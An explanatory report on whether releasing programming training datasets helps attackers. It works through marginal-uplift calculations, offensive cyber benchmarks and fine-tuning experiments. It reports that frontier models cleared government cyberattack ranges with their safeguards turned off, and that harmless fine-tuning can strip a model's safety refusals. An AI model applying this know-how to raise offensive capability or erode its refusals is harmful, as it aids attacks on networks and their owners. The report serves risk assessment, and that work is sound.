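# Does Publishing Training Data for Code-Generating Models Help Attackers?

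## Programming datasets, base models and offensive tasks

A programming dataset is a curated set of programming tasks with solutions, usually with tests that check them. Developers use these datasets to teach language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, to write code. Laboratories and universities publish many of them for anyone to download. Breaking into computers also takes code, so a release meant for ordinary software work might help an attacker too. The marginal uplift of a release is the difference between what someone can do with it and what the same person could do with the best alternative.

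The AI laboratory DeepMind released the CodeContests dataset in February 2022 so that others could build on its results, as it explained in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022). DeepMind had used the dataset to train AlphaCode, its code-writing system.

The problems come from programming contests, where competitors have a few hours to write short programs that must be both correct and fast. In one problem, Backspace, the program receives two strings and must decide whether a typist could produce the second by typing the first and pressing backspace in place of some of its letters. The record for a problem like this contains the full statement with an example or two, a difficulty rating, tags that hint at the method, correct and incorrect programs submitted by contestants, and tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level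 Code Generation with AlphaCode*, count 13,328 problems for training and 282 more for validation and testing. The average training problem has about 922 submissions in C++, Python and Java, a little over a third of them correct, which makes about 12 million programs in the training set.

Most of the data in *CodeContests* was already on the public web. DeepMind scraped new problems from the contest site Codeforces and merged them with two older public collections, Description2Code and CodeNet, which according to the dataset's notes brought in material from Aizu, AtCoder, CodeChef and HackerEarth. The main addition was extra tests, which were needed because Codeforces does not display its longer test cases in full, so a program could pass every visible test and still be wrong. Li and colleagues made new inputs by altering old ones (flipping bits, changing numbers, swapping characters), ran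 30 correct solutions on each, and kept the input only if all 30 agreed on the output. When they checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems, 62 percent were wrong before the extra tests and some filtering, and 4 percent were wrong afterwards. The tests still let through many programs that gave right answers too slowly.

The download is about 3 gibibytes and includes code for running a solution against the tests. Its licence lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. DeepMind did not release AlphaCode itself. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be*, a December 2022 paper on AI in programming education, noted that the public had no access to the system in any form.

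AlphaCode's results also depended on more than the dataset. DeepMind had first trained its models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of code from the hosting site GitHub. For each contest problem, the system then generated up to millions of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2 percent of the held-out problems. Li and colleagues found that models trained on GitHub code alone could solve very few contest problems, so the small dataset mattered a great deal, but it was used to train a model that could already write code.

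That starting point is the base model, the model an actor has before training on the dataset, whether or not someone has already tuned it to follow instructions. In 2022 a person who wanted to use CodeContests had few strong base models to choose from. Today the same person can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. The same 3 gibibytes of data may therefore add much less than they once did, because a recent base model may already have learned most of what it would learn from training on them.

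### Four kinds of training data

Raw code is used in bulk for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, published in 2026, holds more than 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories. The version filtered for training is 15.9 terabytes, or roughly 4.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. From such a corpus, a model learns the grammar of programming languages, the common libraries, and how the files of a project refer to one another. The files are not marked as answers to questions, so The Stack is not a programming dataset in the sense defined above. However, the same article warns that the corpus may include malicious code, which means that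 a model can be exposed to some offensive material before it is trained on any exercises.

Problem-solution pairs, such as those in CodeContests, teach a model to go from a description of what a program should do to a method for doing it. In 2026, the Japanese contest site AtCoder was offering its archive for AI training. The package includes more than 5,000 problems, over 30 million accepted solutions in 112 programming languages, and test files that contestants never saw. AtCoder licenses the archive to customers rather than publishing it openly.

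Some programming datasets include the reasoning behind each solution, which the finished code alone doesn't show. A stronger model works through each problem at length, and the dataset places its reasoning before the final program. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning (2025) has about 735,000 Python solutions to about 28,000 contest problems, some of which came from CodeContests. Each solution includes reasoning by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Nemotron Datasets*, NVIDIA's index of its open data, lists both reasoning data and pretraining corpora. NVIDIA also releases the training recipes.

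The usual method for making such data is public. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey from Beihang University, Alibaba and more than two dozen other institutions, describes how to gather problems, remove any that overlap with the tests used for evaluation, select for quality and difficulty, have a model generate the reasoning, and filter the solutions. If the stronger model used to generate the reasoning is open-weight, an actor with enough computing power could produce similar data independently. The uplift from the published set would then come more from saving that actor money and time than from supplying a missing skill.

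Some programming datasets contain agent trajectories. An agent is a model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, and a trajectory records, in order, its reasoning, commands and results during a task. Typically the task is to fix a bug in a real repository. SWE-smith, which John Yang and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 50,000 such tasks from 128 Python repositories and some 5,000 trajectories in which one of Anthropic's Claude models solved a task. A model trained on these trajectories gets examples of how to search unfamiliar code, reproduce a fault, try a change and recover when the change fails. Contest problems require almost none of this because the problem statement contains everything the solver needs.

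### How the data changes a model

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the model what to write. Training on a contest problem goes like this. The model receives the problem statement, x. It assigns a probability to every token that might come first in the solution. The training program looks up the token that actually comes first, y₁, and computes a penalty, −log p(y₁ | x), which is small if the model thought that token likely and large if it did not. Then the model receives the true first token and predicts the second, and so on to the end of the solution. The total penalty is

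L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Finally, the training program shifts all the weights slightly to lower L and moves on to the next example. It never runs the solution code. The model learns to imitate the text of the solutions, and if the record includes a stronger model's reasoning or an agent's commands, it learns to imitate those by the same arithmetic.

Nearly two thirds of the submissions in CodeContests are wrong, so a model trained to imitate them could learn to write incorrect solutions. Li and colleagues kept the wrong submissions but labelled every example as correct or incorrect, so that the model could learn from both. When they later wanted an answer, they always supplied the label for a correct solution. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, peaked at a tenth of its value in pretraining. Fine-tuning of this sort adjusts a model that can already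 write code.

Reinforcement learning from tests uses the same records, but the model reads the problem and writes several complete programs of its own. A separate program runs each one on the tests in an isolated environment and gives it a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training program then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. A common version weights each attempt's update by r − b, where r is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward across the group. If the model writes eight programs and two pass, b is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If none passes, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

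Reinforcement learning needs no human solutions, but it does need good tests and a base model that sometimes succeeds. An incorrect program that passes a weak test earns the full reward, and training then makes that kind of error more common. This is why DeepMind's care over its tests still matters years after AlphaCode became obsolete, and why AtCoder advertises its hidden test files as material for reward signals. Agents are trained the same way, but with longer attempts. The model works on a repository for many steps, and the reward depends on whether the project's tests pass at the end.

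Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a way of working that the base model rarely or never showed, if the examples contain it. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the model reliable at what the base model could already do some of the time. Test results can make it easy to confuse occasional success with reliable success, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 5 percent of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent but a pass@20 of about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Training might raise pass@1 a lot while hardly changing pass@20, which may be the more important measure for an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked.

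### Offensive tasks and the tests for them

A skill is offence-relevant here if it is used in any of four activities. The first is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that let an outsider make it misbehave. The second is writing exploits, code that uses such a flaw to take control of the machine or gain access to its data. The third is writing malware, programs that do harm once they are running on someone else's computer. The fourth is moving through networks, where attackers use access to one machine to reach others until they get to their target.

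Defenders do some of this work every day, but how much varies by task. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a model released only to selected partners, Anthropic sorts the requests it monitors by how often they are benign. It treats vulnerability detection as frequently benign, exploit development as sometimes benign and highly risky, and the making of computer worms as almost never benign. Ordinary programming data is closest to the benign end of this range. Someone who fixes bugs in large repositories practises reading unfamiliar code for mistakes, which include vulnerabilities. A contest problem has no machine to attack and no defender, and its solver never has to work out how a program behaves on input its author did not expect. A reasonable guess is that training on trajectories from real repositories would help a model with offensive tasks more than training on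 contest solutions, though only training experiments can settle this.

Most tests of offensive skill use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which the solver breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. These tasks are easy to grade automatically because the string is either right or wrong. InterCode-CTF (2023) consists of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench (2024) has 200 harder tasks from CSAW, a student competition run by New York University. Cybench (2024) has 40 tasks from four competitions.

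*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 real open-source projects, rather than on prepared puzzles. The agent receives a project's code and a short description of a vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the agent must carry out all the steps of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network. The institute estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

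Together these tests cover vulnerabilities, exploits and movement through networks fairly well, but none directly scores malware writing. Their results are not on a common scale. They also do not estimate how likely real attacks are, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, says is true of all such benchmarks.

Leading models have now largely solved most of these benchmarks. As early as December 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's offensive abilities, reported that a simple agent had scored 95 percent on InterCode-CTF. In Anthropic's tests on Cybench, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of 35 challenges in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about frontier models. Anthropic gives no score for NYU CTF Bench alongside these results, but it says the model has saturated nearly all of its CTF-style evaluations.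 NYU CTF Bench has much the same kind of tasks, so probably few of its 200 remain unsolved.

CyberGym was a hard test for less than a year. When it appeared in June 2025, the best combinations of model and agent software scored about 20 percent. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 67 percent and Mythos Preview 83 percent, with one attempt per task. Researchers have since built harder tests. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) require agents to find, prove and patch each of 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. In ExploitGym, agents start with an input that triggers a flaw and must extend it into a working exploit, across 898 cases that include the Linux kernel. By September 2026, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed ExploitGym among its cyber tests, but not Cybench or CyberGym.

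Models have also beaten the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos soon cleared all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no one was defending the network.

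These scores come from the strongest closed models. A model that already solves every Cybench challenge cannot score higher after training on another dataset, so Cybench cannot show whether that dataset made it more capable. Small open-weight base models start with far lower scores, and an old test such as InterCode-CTF can still be used to measure a change in them.

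## How marginal uplift is defined and calculated

Suppose a small open-weight model solves more InterCode-CTF tasks after training on a new programming dataset. The improvement shows that the data changed the model, but not that releasing the data helps an attacker, who might have done just as well with an older dataset or with a better model that needs no further training.

Researchers developed the idea of marginal risk in the debate over open model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the amount by which they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet.

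### The marginal-risk framework, from weights to datasets

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, a skill that a model might learn from a programming dataset. Most of their analysis of model weights also applies to training data.

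1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources. For vulnerability detection these range from lone hackers to states. With a dataset, the analyst must also say which base model the attacker would train and with how much computing power, because the files do nothing until someone trains on them.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. For a dataset published today, the existing risk also includes every open-weight model that can find vulnerabilities as it stands.
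3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, pay outsiders to report bugs, and run the same detection tools on their own code.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used open models to automate vulnerability detection. For a dataset, the evidence would come mainly from training experiments.
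5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already extended the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool. Defenders can train on a public dataset too.
6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

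They concluded that the marginal risk of open models in vulnerability detection was low. That conclusion has held up less well than the steps. Frontier models can now find most of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. These advances affect step 2 as much as step 4. Open-weight models can now do more for an attacker, but so can the attacker's other tools, and a new dataset has to improve on all of them.

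Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They argued that none of those six could show on its own that open models had raised the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

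The framework offers no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, so a low marginal risk does not settle whether to publish. It also does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Applying it to data instead of weights adds a complication, because everyone who downloads a model's weights gets the same model, but what someone gets out of a dataset depends on their base model and computing power. The same dataset can therefore give one actor a large uplift and another none.

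### Raw gain and marginal uplift

Let S(m) be the share of a fixed set of offensive tasks that model m solves. Let B be the base model, and B + D the same model after training on dataset D. The raw gain is

G = S(B + D) − S(B).

To calculate the marginal uplift, take one actor with a certain budget, computing power and skill. List every model that this actor could obtain or train without D, and call the best score on the list S₀. Now add every model that the actor could train with D, and call the best score on the longer list S₁. The marginal uplift is

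U = S₁ − S₀.

The marginal uplift U is never negative, because an actor who has something better than D can ignore D. U can be zero even when G is large. The actor's options once D is published include stronger models trained on D and models trained on D together with older data, so an experiment with one small model covers only one option.

The formula also assumes that the actor finds and uses the best item on the list. Some AI companies make a similar assumption when they reserve the right to weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question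 whether attackers would always know about the model or be able to switch, and think it unlikely that a second model would add nothing.

All three doubts apply to datasets. A famous laboratory's release, with clean files and a ready-made training recipe, may reach people who would never have found an equivalent collection on an obscure page. A developer can also easily train on both the new dataset and an existing one. If the two teach different things, adding the new one may improve the model even where each gives the same score alone.

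Some releases save the actor money or time without raising the best score anyone could reach. For these, let C₀(s) be the lowest cost of reaching score s without the dataset, and C₁(s) the lowest cost with it. The uplift is then the saving,

C₀(s) − C₁(s).

As an invented example, suppose that a published dataset contains contest solutions with reasoning, that generating equivalent data with an open-weight model costs $50,000, and that training on it costs another $5,000. Downloading the dataset for free cuts the total from $55,000 to $5,000. A group with a million dollars reaches the same score as before and saves $50,000. Someone with only $10,000 can now reach a score they couldn't afford before, so U is greater than zero for that person. How much a cost saving matters therefore depends on how many would-be attackers can afford the lower total but not the higher one.

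Other researchers have measured AI's help to attackers by cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. They identified the steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the chance that each step succeeds, an approach they think may carry over better to other kinds of risk.

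### The four comparisons a study needs

Comparing the trained model with the base model gives the raw gain. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same prompts, tools and number of attempts.

A sound study also trains the same base model on an equal amount of neutral data, such as ordinary conversation, with the same settings. Almost any fine-tuning can change a score, for instance by teaching a model to format its commands properly. It can also make a model refuse less often. Tse and colleagues note that harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. If a base model refuses a third of the hacking tasks and training on cooking questions stops the refusals, its score may jump even though the model has learned nothing about hacking.

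Comparing a model trained on the new dataset with the same base model trained on already public data shows what the new dataset adds. If the new dataset is a collection of contest problems, the public data could be CodeContests or OpenCodeReasoning. Both training runs should use the same amount of data and computing power, or the larger dataset may produce the better model only because of its size.

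The last comparison is with the best other model the actor could get. It is the hardest to do well because the other models should get the same effort. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on security exercises to estimate the worst that attackers could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company could not give every rival model the same training. It therefore underestimated the rivals, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This error would undermine a finding of large uplift, but not a finding of little uplift.

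A comparison can also understate marginal uplift. Wallace and colleagues planned to use a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests as their closed-model baseline. This sets an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. A real attacker may get less, so this kind of comparison can make a release look safer than it is.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves 20 percent of a set of offensive tasks before training on a new dataset and 30 percent after.

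| Compared with | Score | Lead of the newly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 20% | 10 points |
| Same model, neutral data | 22% | 8 points |
| Same model, older public data | 27% | 3 points |
| Best available alternative | 33% | −3 points |

The raw gain is 10 percentage points. Training on almost any data would have produced two of those points, and the older public data would have added another five, so three are due to what is new in the dataset. The marginal uplift is still zero, because an actor who can already get 33 percent gains nothing from a model that gets 30 percent.

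That answer could change in two cases. If the actor cannot get the 33 percent model, perhaps because its provider has blocked the account, the best remaining option is the older public data, and the uplift is 3 points. If the 33 percent model has open weights, the actor could train it on the new dataset. If that raised the result to 36 percent, the uplift would again be 3 points, so a study should include this training run before reporting no uplift.

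### How much of a difference is noise

Cybench has 40 tasks, which is not many for detecting a gain of 10 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly −9 to +29 points, so the data are compatible with a large gain and with a loss. About 140 tasks would narrow the interval enough for an observed difference of 10 points to exclude zero. The 3-point lead over older data would need around 1,700 tasks, more than even CyberGym has.

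Researchers can do much better by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results one task at a time. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are hopeless for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the number of tasks that only the trained model solves, c the number that only the base model solves, and n the total. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

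√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, the base model solves 8 of 40 tasks and the trained model solves 12. If the trained model solves the same 8 and 4 more, then b is 4, c is 0, and the standard error falls to 4.7 points. If it gains 6 tasks and loses 2, then b is 6, c is 2, and the standard error is 6.9 points. Pairing reduces the standard error most when the trained model solves new tasks and still solves all the tasks the base model solved.

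Even the tidier case is weak evidence. If training had no effect, and each of the four changed tasks were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the trained model 1 time in 16. Repeating the attempts would show whether a particular success was luck, but it would not make 40 tasks representative of hacking in general or show how much the result depends on one training run. Researchers can check the latter only by training again with a different random seed. Wallace and colleagues found uncertainty of several percentage points in some of their tests, particularly those in which agents carried out cyber tasks, and warned that this made it hard to tell whether two models really differed.

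### Reliability or new ability

A gain of 10 points can come from new ability or from greater reliability, and pass@k scores help to separate the two. For a task with success rate p per independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Researchers do not know p, so they run n attempts, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

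where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula gives only 67 percent, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

Suppose the base model solves half of the 40 tasks in 40 percent of attempts and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 is 20 percent and its pass@10 is about 50 percent. If training raises the success rate on the tasks it can already solve from 40 to 60 percent, pass@1 rises to 30 percent and pass@10 stays at about 50 percent. If training instead leaves that rate unchanged but enables the model to solve ten more tasks in 40 percent of attempts, pass@1 also rises to 30 percent, but pass@10 rises to about 75 percent. When pass@k is plotted against k, the curves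 from before and after training therefore meet as k grows if the model has only become more reliable, but stay apart if it can solve new tasks.

The test can miss a low success rate. A model that fails 100 times in a row may still succeed up to about 3 percent of the time, so an ability that looks new may have already existed at a very low rate. This distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who can make only a few attempts.

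The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that reaching a pass@k of 75 percent on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks would take 367 attempts per task. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Greater reliability matters more against live systems because each attempt is a chance for someone to notice. Raising a model's success rate from 5 to 20 percent reduces the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 5.

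### From benchmark score to harm

Nobody is harmed when a model finds a hidden string in a practice exercise. To get from scores to damage, Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, break the expected harm of a particular kind of attack into four factors:

H = N × A × P × L.

N is the number of actors who attempt an attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the damage from each success. The marginal risk is H with the new technology minus H without it.

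P depends on a chain of steps that must all succeed. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Raising one step from 50 to 60 percent increases the overall chance by a fifth. If that step already succeeded 95 percent of the time, raising it to 100 percent would increase the overall chance by only about a twentieth. The same improvement on a benchmark can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether attackers were limited by the skill it measures.

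Murray and colleagues found too few real incidents to estimate these effects directly, so their method uses expert estimates. An expert might consider the hardest coding task that a model can reliably solve and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. The experts give a best guess with a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. A simulation then combines the estimates for all the factors. The method makes the reasoning explicit, but experts still have to judge how a benchmark score relates to P.

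*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated higher risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios when attackers used the AI available at the time than when they did not. No single factor accounted for the increase, and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Studies like this use an attacker with little or no AI as the baseline. Measuring the marginal uplift from publishing a dataset requires a stricter baseline, an attacker who already has today's models.

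Small changes in the factors multiply. A dataset that made attacks cheaper might draw in more actors and let each try more often, and a better model might make attacks succeed more often and do more damage. If all four factors rose by 10 percent, expected harm would rise by 46 percent. A release that had a small effect on test scores could in principle have a larger effect on harm, but only if it also changed the other factors.

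Publishing training data for code-generating models may not help attackers much. *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that hackers may not want to spend time and money changing techniques that already work. It also suggests that training models on cyber tasks would especially help actors who run operations often enough to have rich data of their own. Such actors probably have the least use for public programming exercises.

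The calculation should also include defenders' gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks succeed 2 percent of the time, and that a tenth of attackers train on a new dataset and raise their rate to 2.2 percent. The average becomes 2.02 percent. If defenders use the same data to find and fix enough flaws to cut every attacker's success rate by 2 percent of its value, the average falls to about 1.98 percent, slightly lower than before the release. Defenders need only a small effect here because a patch, once written and installed, works against all attackers, including those who never trained on the dataset.

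On the defensive side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. It also warns that tools for finding vulnerabilities help attackers, and treats whether attackers or defenders benefit more as an open question. For ordinary programming data, the sign of the net effect is therefore uncertain even where U is positive.

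### When many small steps add up

If each publisher compares its release only with what is already out, a series of individually acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable uplift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose ten datasets appear one after another, and each raises attackers' best score by 3 percentage points. Every publisher can truthfully report a small uplift, even though the score rises from 20 to 50 percent overall. The mistake is to judge each increase against a limit without also checking their sum.

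Noise makes this worse, because an experiment with 40 tasks cannot detect a step of 3 points. All ten publishers might therefore report no significant uplift. It would be more honest to report the largest uplift the data cannot rule out. In the worked example, that upper bound would be far above 3 points.

A different problem arises when two laboratories publish equivalent datasets in the same week. Each can say that its own adds nothing because the other is available, but together they may add a lot. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single company changed the outcome, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every one of them liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same danger when a company includes the systems it expects from competitors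 in its baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Several authors conclude that the latest release cannot be the only baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge each open-weight release against the one before, particularly as nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models now available, and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which they use. In OpenAI's own study, Wallace and colleagues argue that the marginal risk of gpt-oss was small, but add that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous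 levels without any one of them standing out.

The best reply is that a publisher controls only its own release. If attackers already have a better alternative, withholding a dataset does not take that alternative away, and researchers and defenders lose the use of the data. Small steps also do not always accumulate. A thousand datasets that each provide zero uplift provide zero in total, as long as attackers gain nothing from combining them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even while models improve.

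This reply justifies asking about marginal uplift, but not ignoring other questions. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, consider both marginal uplift and the cumulative growth in capability. They would match the amount of testing to how a release compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for releases well below them. They also want developers to review periodically whether cumulative growth calls for a different threshold. Under their proposal, the threshold also depends on how well society can withstand attacks, so the same model might be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another.

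For datasets, the running total should exclude gains from better base models, which may account for most of what attackers have gained since 2023. An experimenter could train one copy of an old base model on the best public data from 2023 and another copy on the best public data available now. The difference in performance between the two copies would show how much the newer datasets had added together, even if no single release had a measurable effect.

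## Experiments that train models on ordinary programming data

The simplest test of whether a programming dataset helps attackers is to train a model on it and then give the model hacking tasks. Researchers have far more often tested such models on other programming tasks. Those results are also relevant, because a dataset that doesn't improve a model's performance on a closely related programming task is unlikely to improve its hacking much.

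### What coding data add to coding

In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how the same base models performed on three benchmarks after training on different sets of agent trajectories. The base models were the 7B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (7 and 32 billion parameters). In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes reported bugs in real Python repositories. In SWT-Bench, it writes tests that expose a reported bug, and in Commit-0, it builds a library from scratch.

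The 32B model fixed 7.0 percent of the bugs before training. It fixed 40.2 percent after training on SWE-smith's roughly 5,000 trajectories, which anyone can download, and 20.6 percent after training instead on SWE-Gym's, of which there are only 491.

Other kinds of programming benefited much less. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, which both consist of bug-fixing trajectories, made the 32B model much better at fixing bugs but worse at writing tests that expose them. Its score on the verified part of SWT-Bench fell from 9.0 percent to 2.8 percent with SWE-Gym and 4.4 percent with R2E-Gym, while SWE-smith raised it only to 10.6 percent. SWT-Bench is probably the closest of the three benchmarks to offensive work, because a test that exposes a bug is similar to an input that triggers a vulnerability, which is what CyberGym requires.

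Xie and colleagues then built a dataset with no bug fixing. In its 4,470 trajectories, drawn from 762 repositories, an agent finds the function that matches a description, finds the code responsible for a reported problem, traces which functions another one calls, or rewrites a function from a description of what it does. A 32B model trained on this dataset fixed 32.4 percent of the bugs and scored 16.9 percent on test writing. *Hybrid-Gym* attributes these results to a skill all the tasks require, finding one's way around a large body of code. Looking for vulnerabilities requires it too, so if any ordinary coding data help attackers, data of this kind are a likely candidate.

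Contest problems look much less useful to attackers. In a smaller experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a model on single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and tested it on an easy part of SWE-bench. They placed each contest problem in a dummy repository so that the agent used the same tools as in the tests. The training did little to help the model fix real bugs, less than training on writing documentation did. CodeContests contains the same kind of problem. If practice on such problems hardly helps a model fix real programs, it probably would not help much with attacking them.

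### New ability or greater reliability

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Many programming datasets also include tests that can be used for reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

The sceptical case comes mainly from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested maths and coding models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and one they trained themselves on maths problems with pictures. They gave each model, and the base model it was trained from, up to hundreds of attempts at every problem. One of the coding models was trained on 12,000 problems from the public collections LeetCode and TACO. With a single attempt, the trained models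 solved more problems, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The coding benchmarks showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain those results because a program has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues also followed one training run. The average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the only two problems they checked, the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions.

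Some later work suggests the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14B model gained 2.1 points at one attempt and lost 3.4 points at 64. That loss is one problem in thirty, so it is weak evidence that the model lost any ability, but it is also no evidence of new ability.

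*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) reports a clear exception. Sun and colleagues created a small programming language based on Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots, so that it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of problems, their base model, Qwen3-4B, solved nothing in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never received a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before returning to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems. Its score then jumped to nearly 100 percent, including on problems outside the training set.

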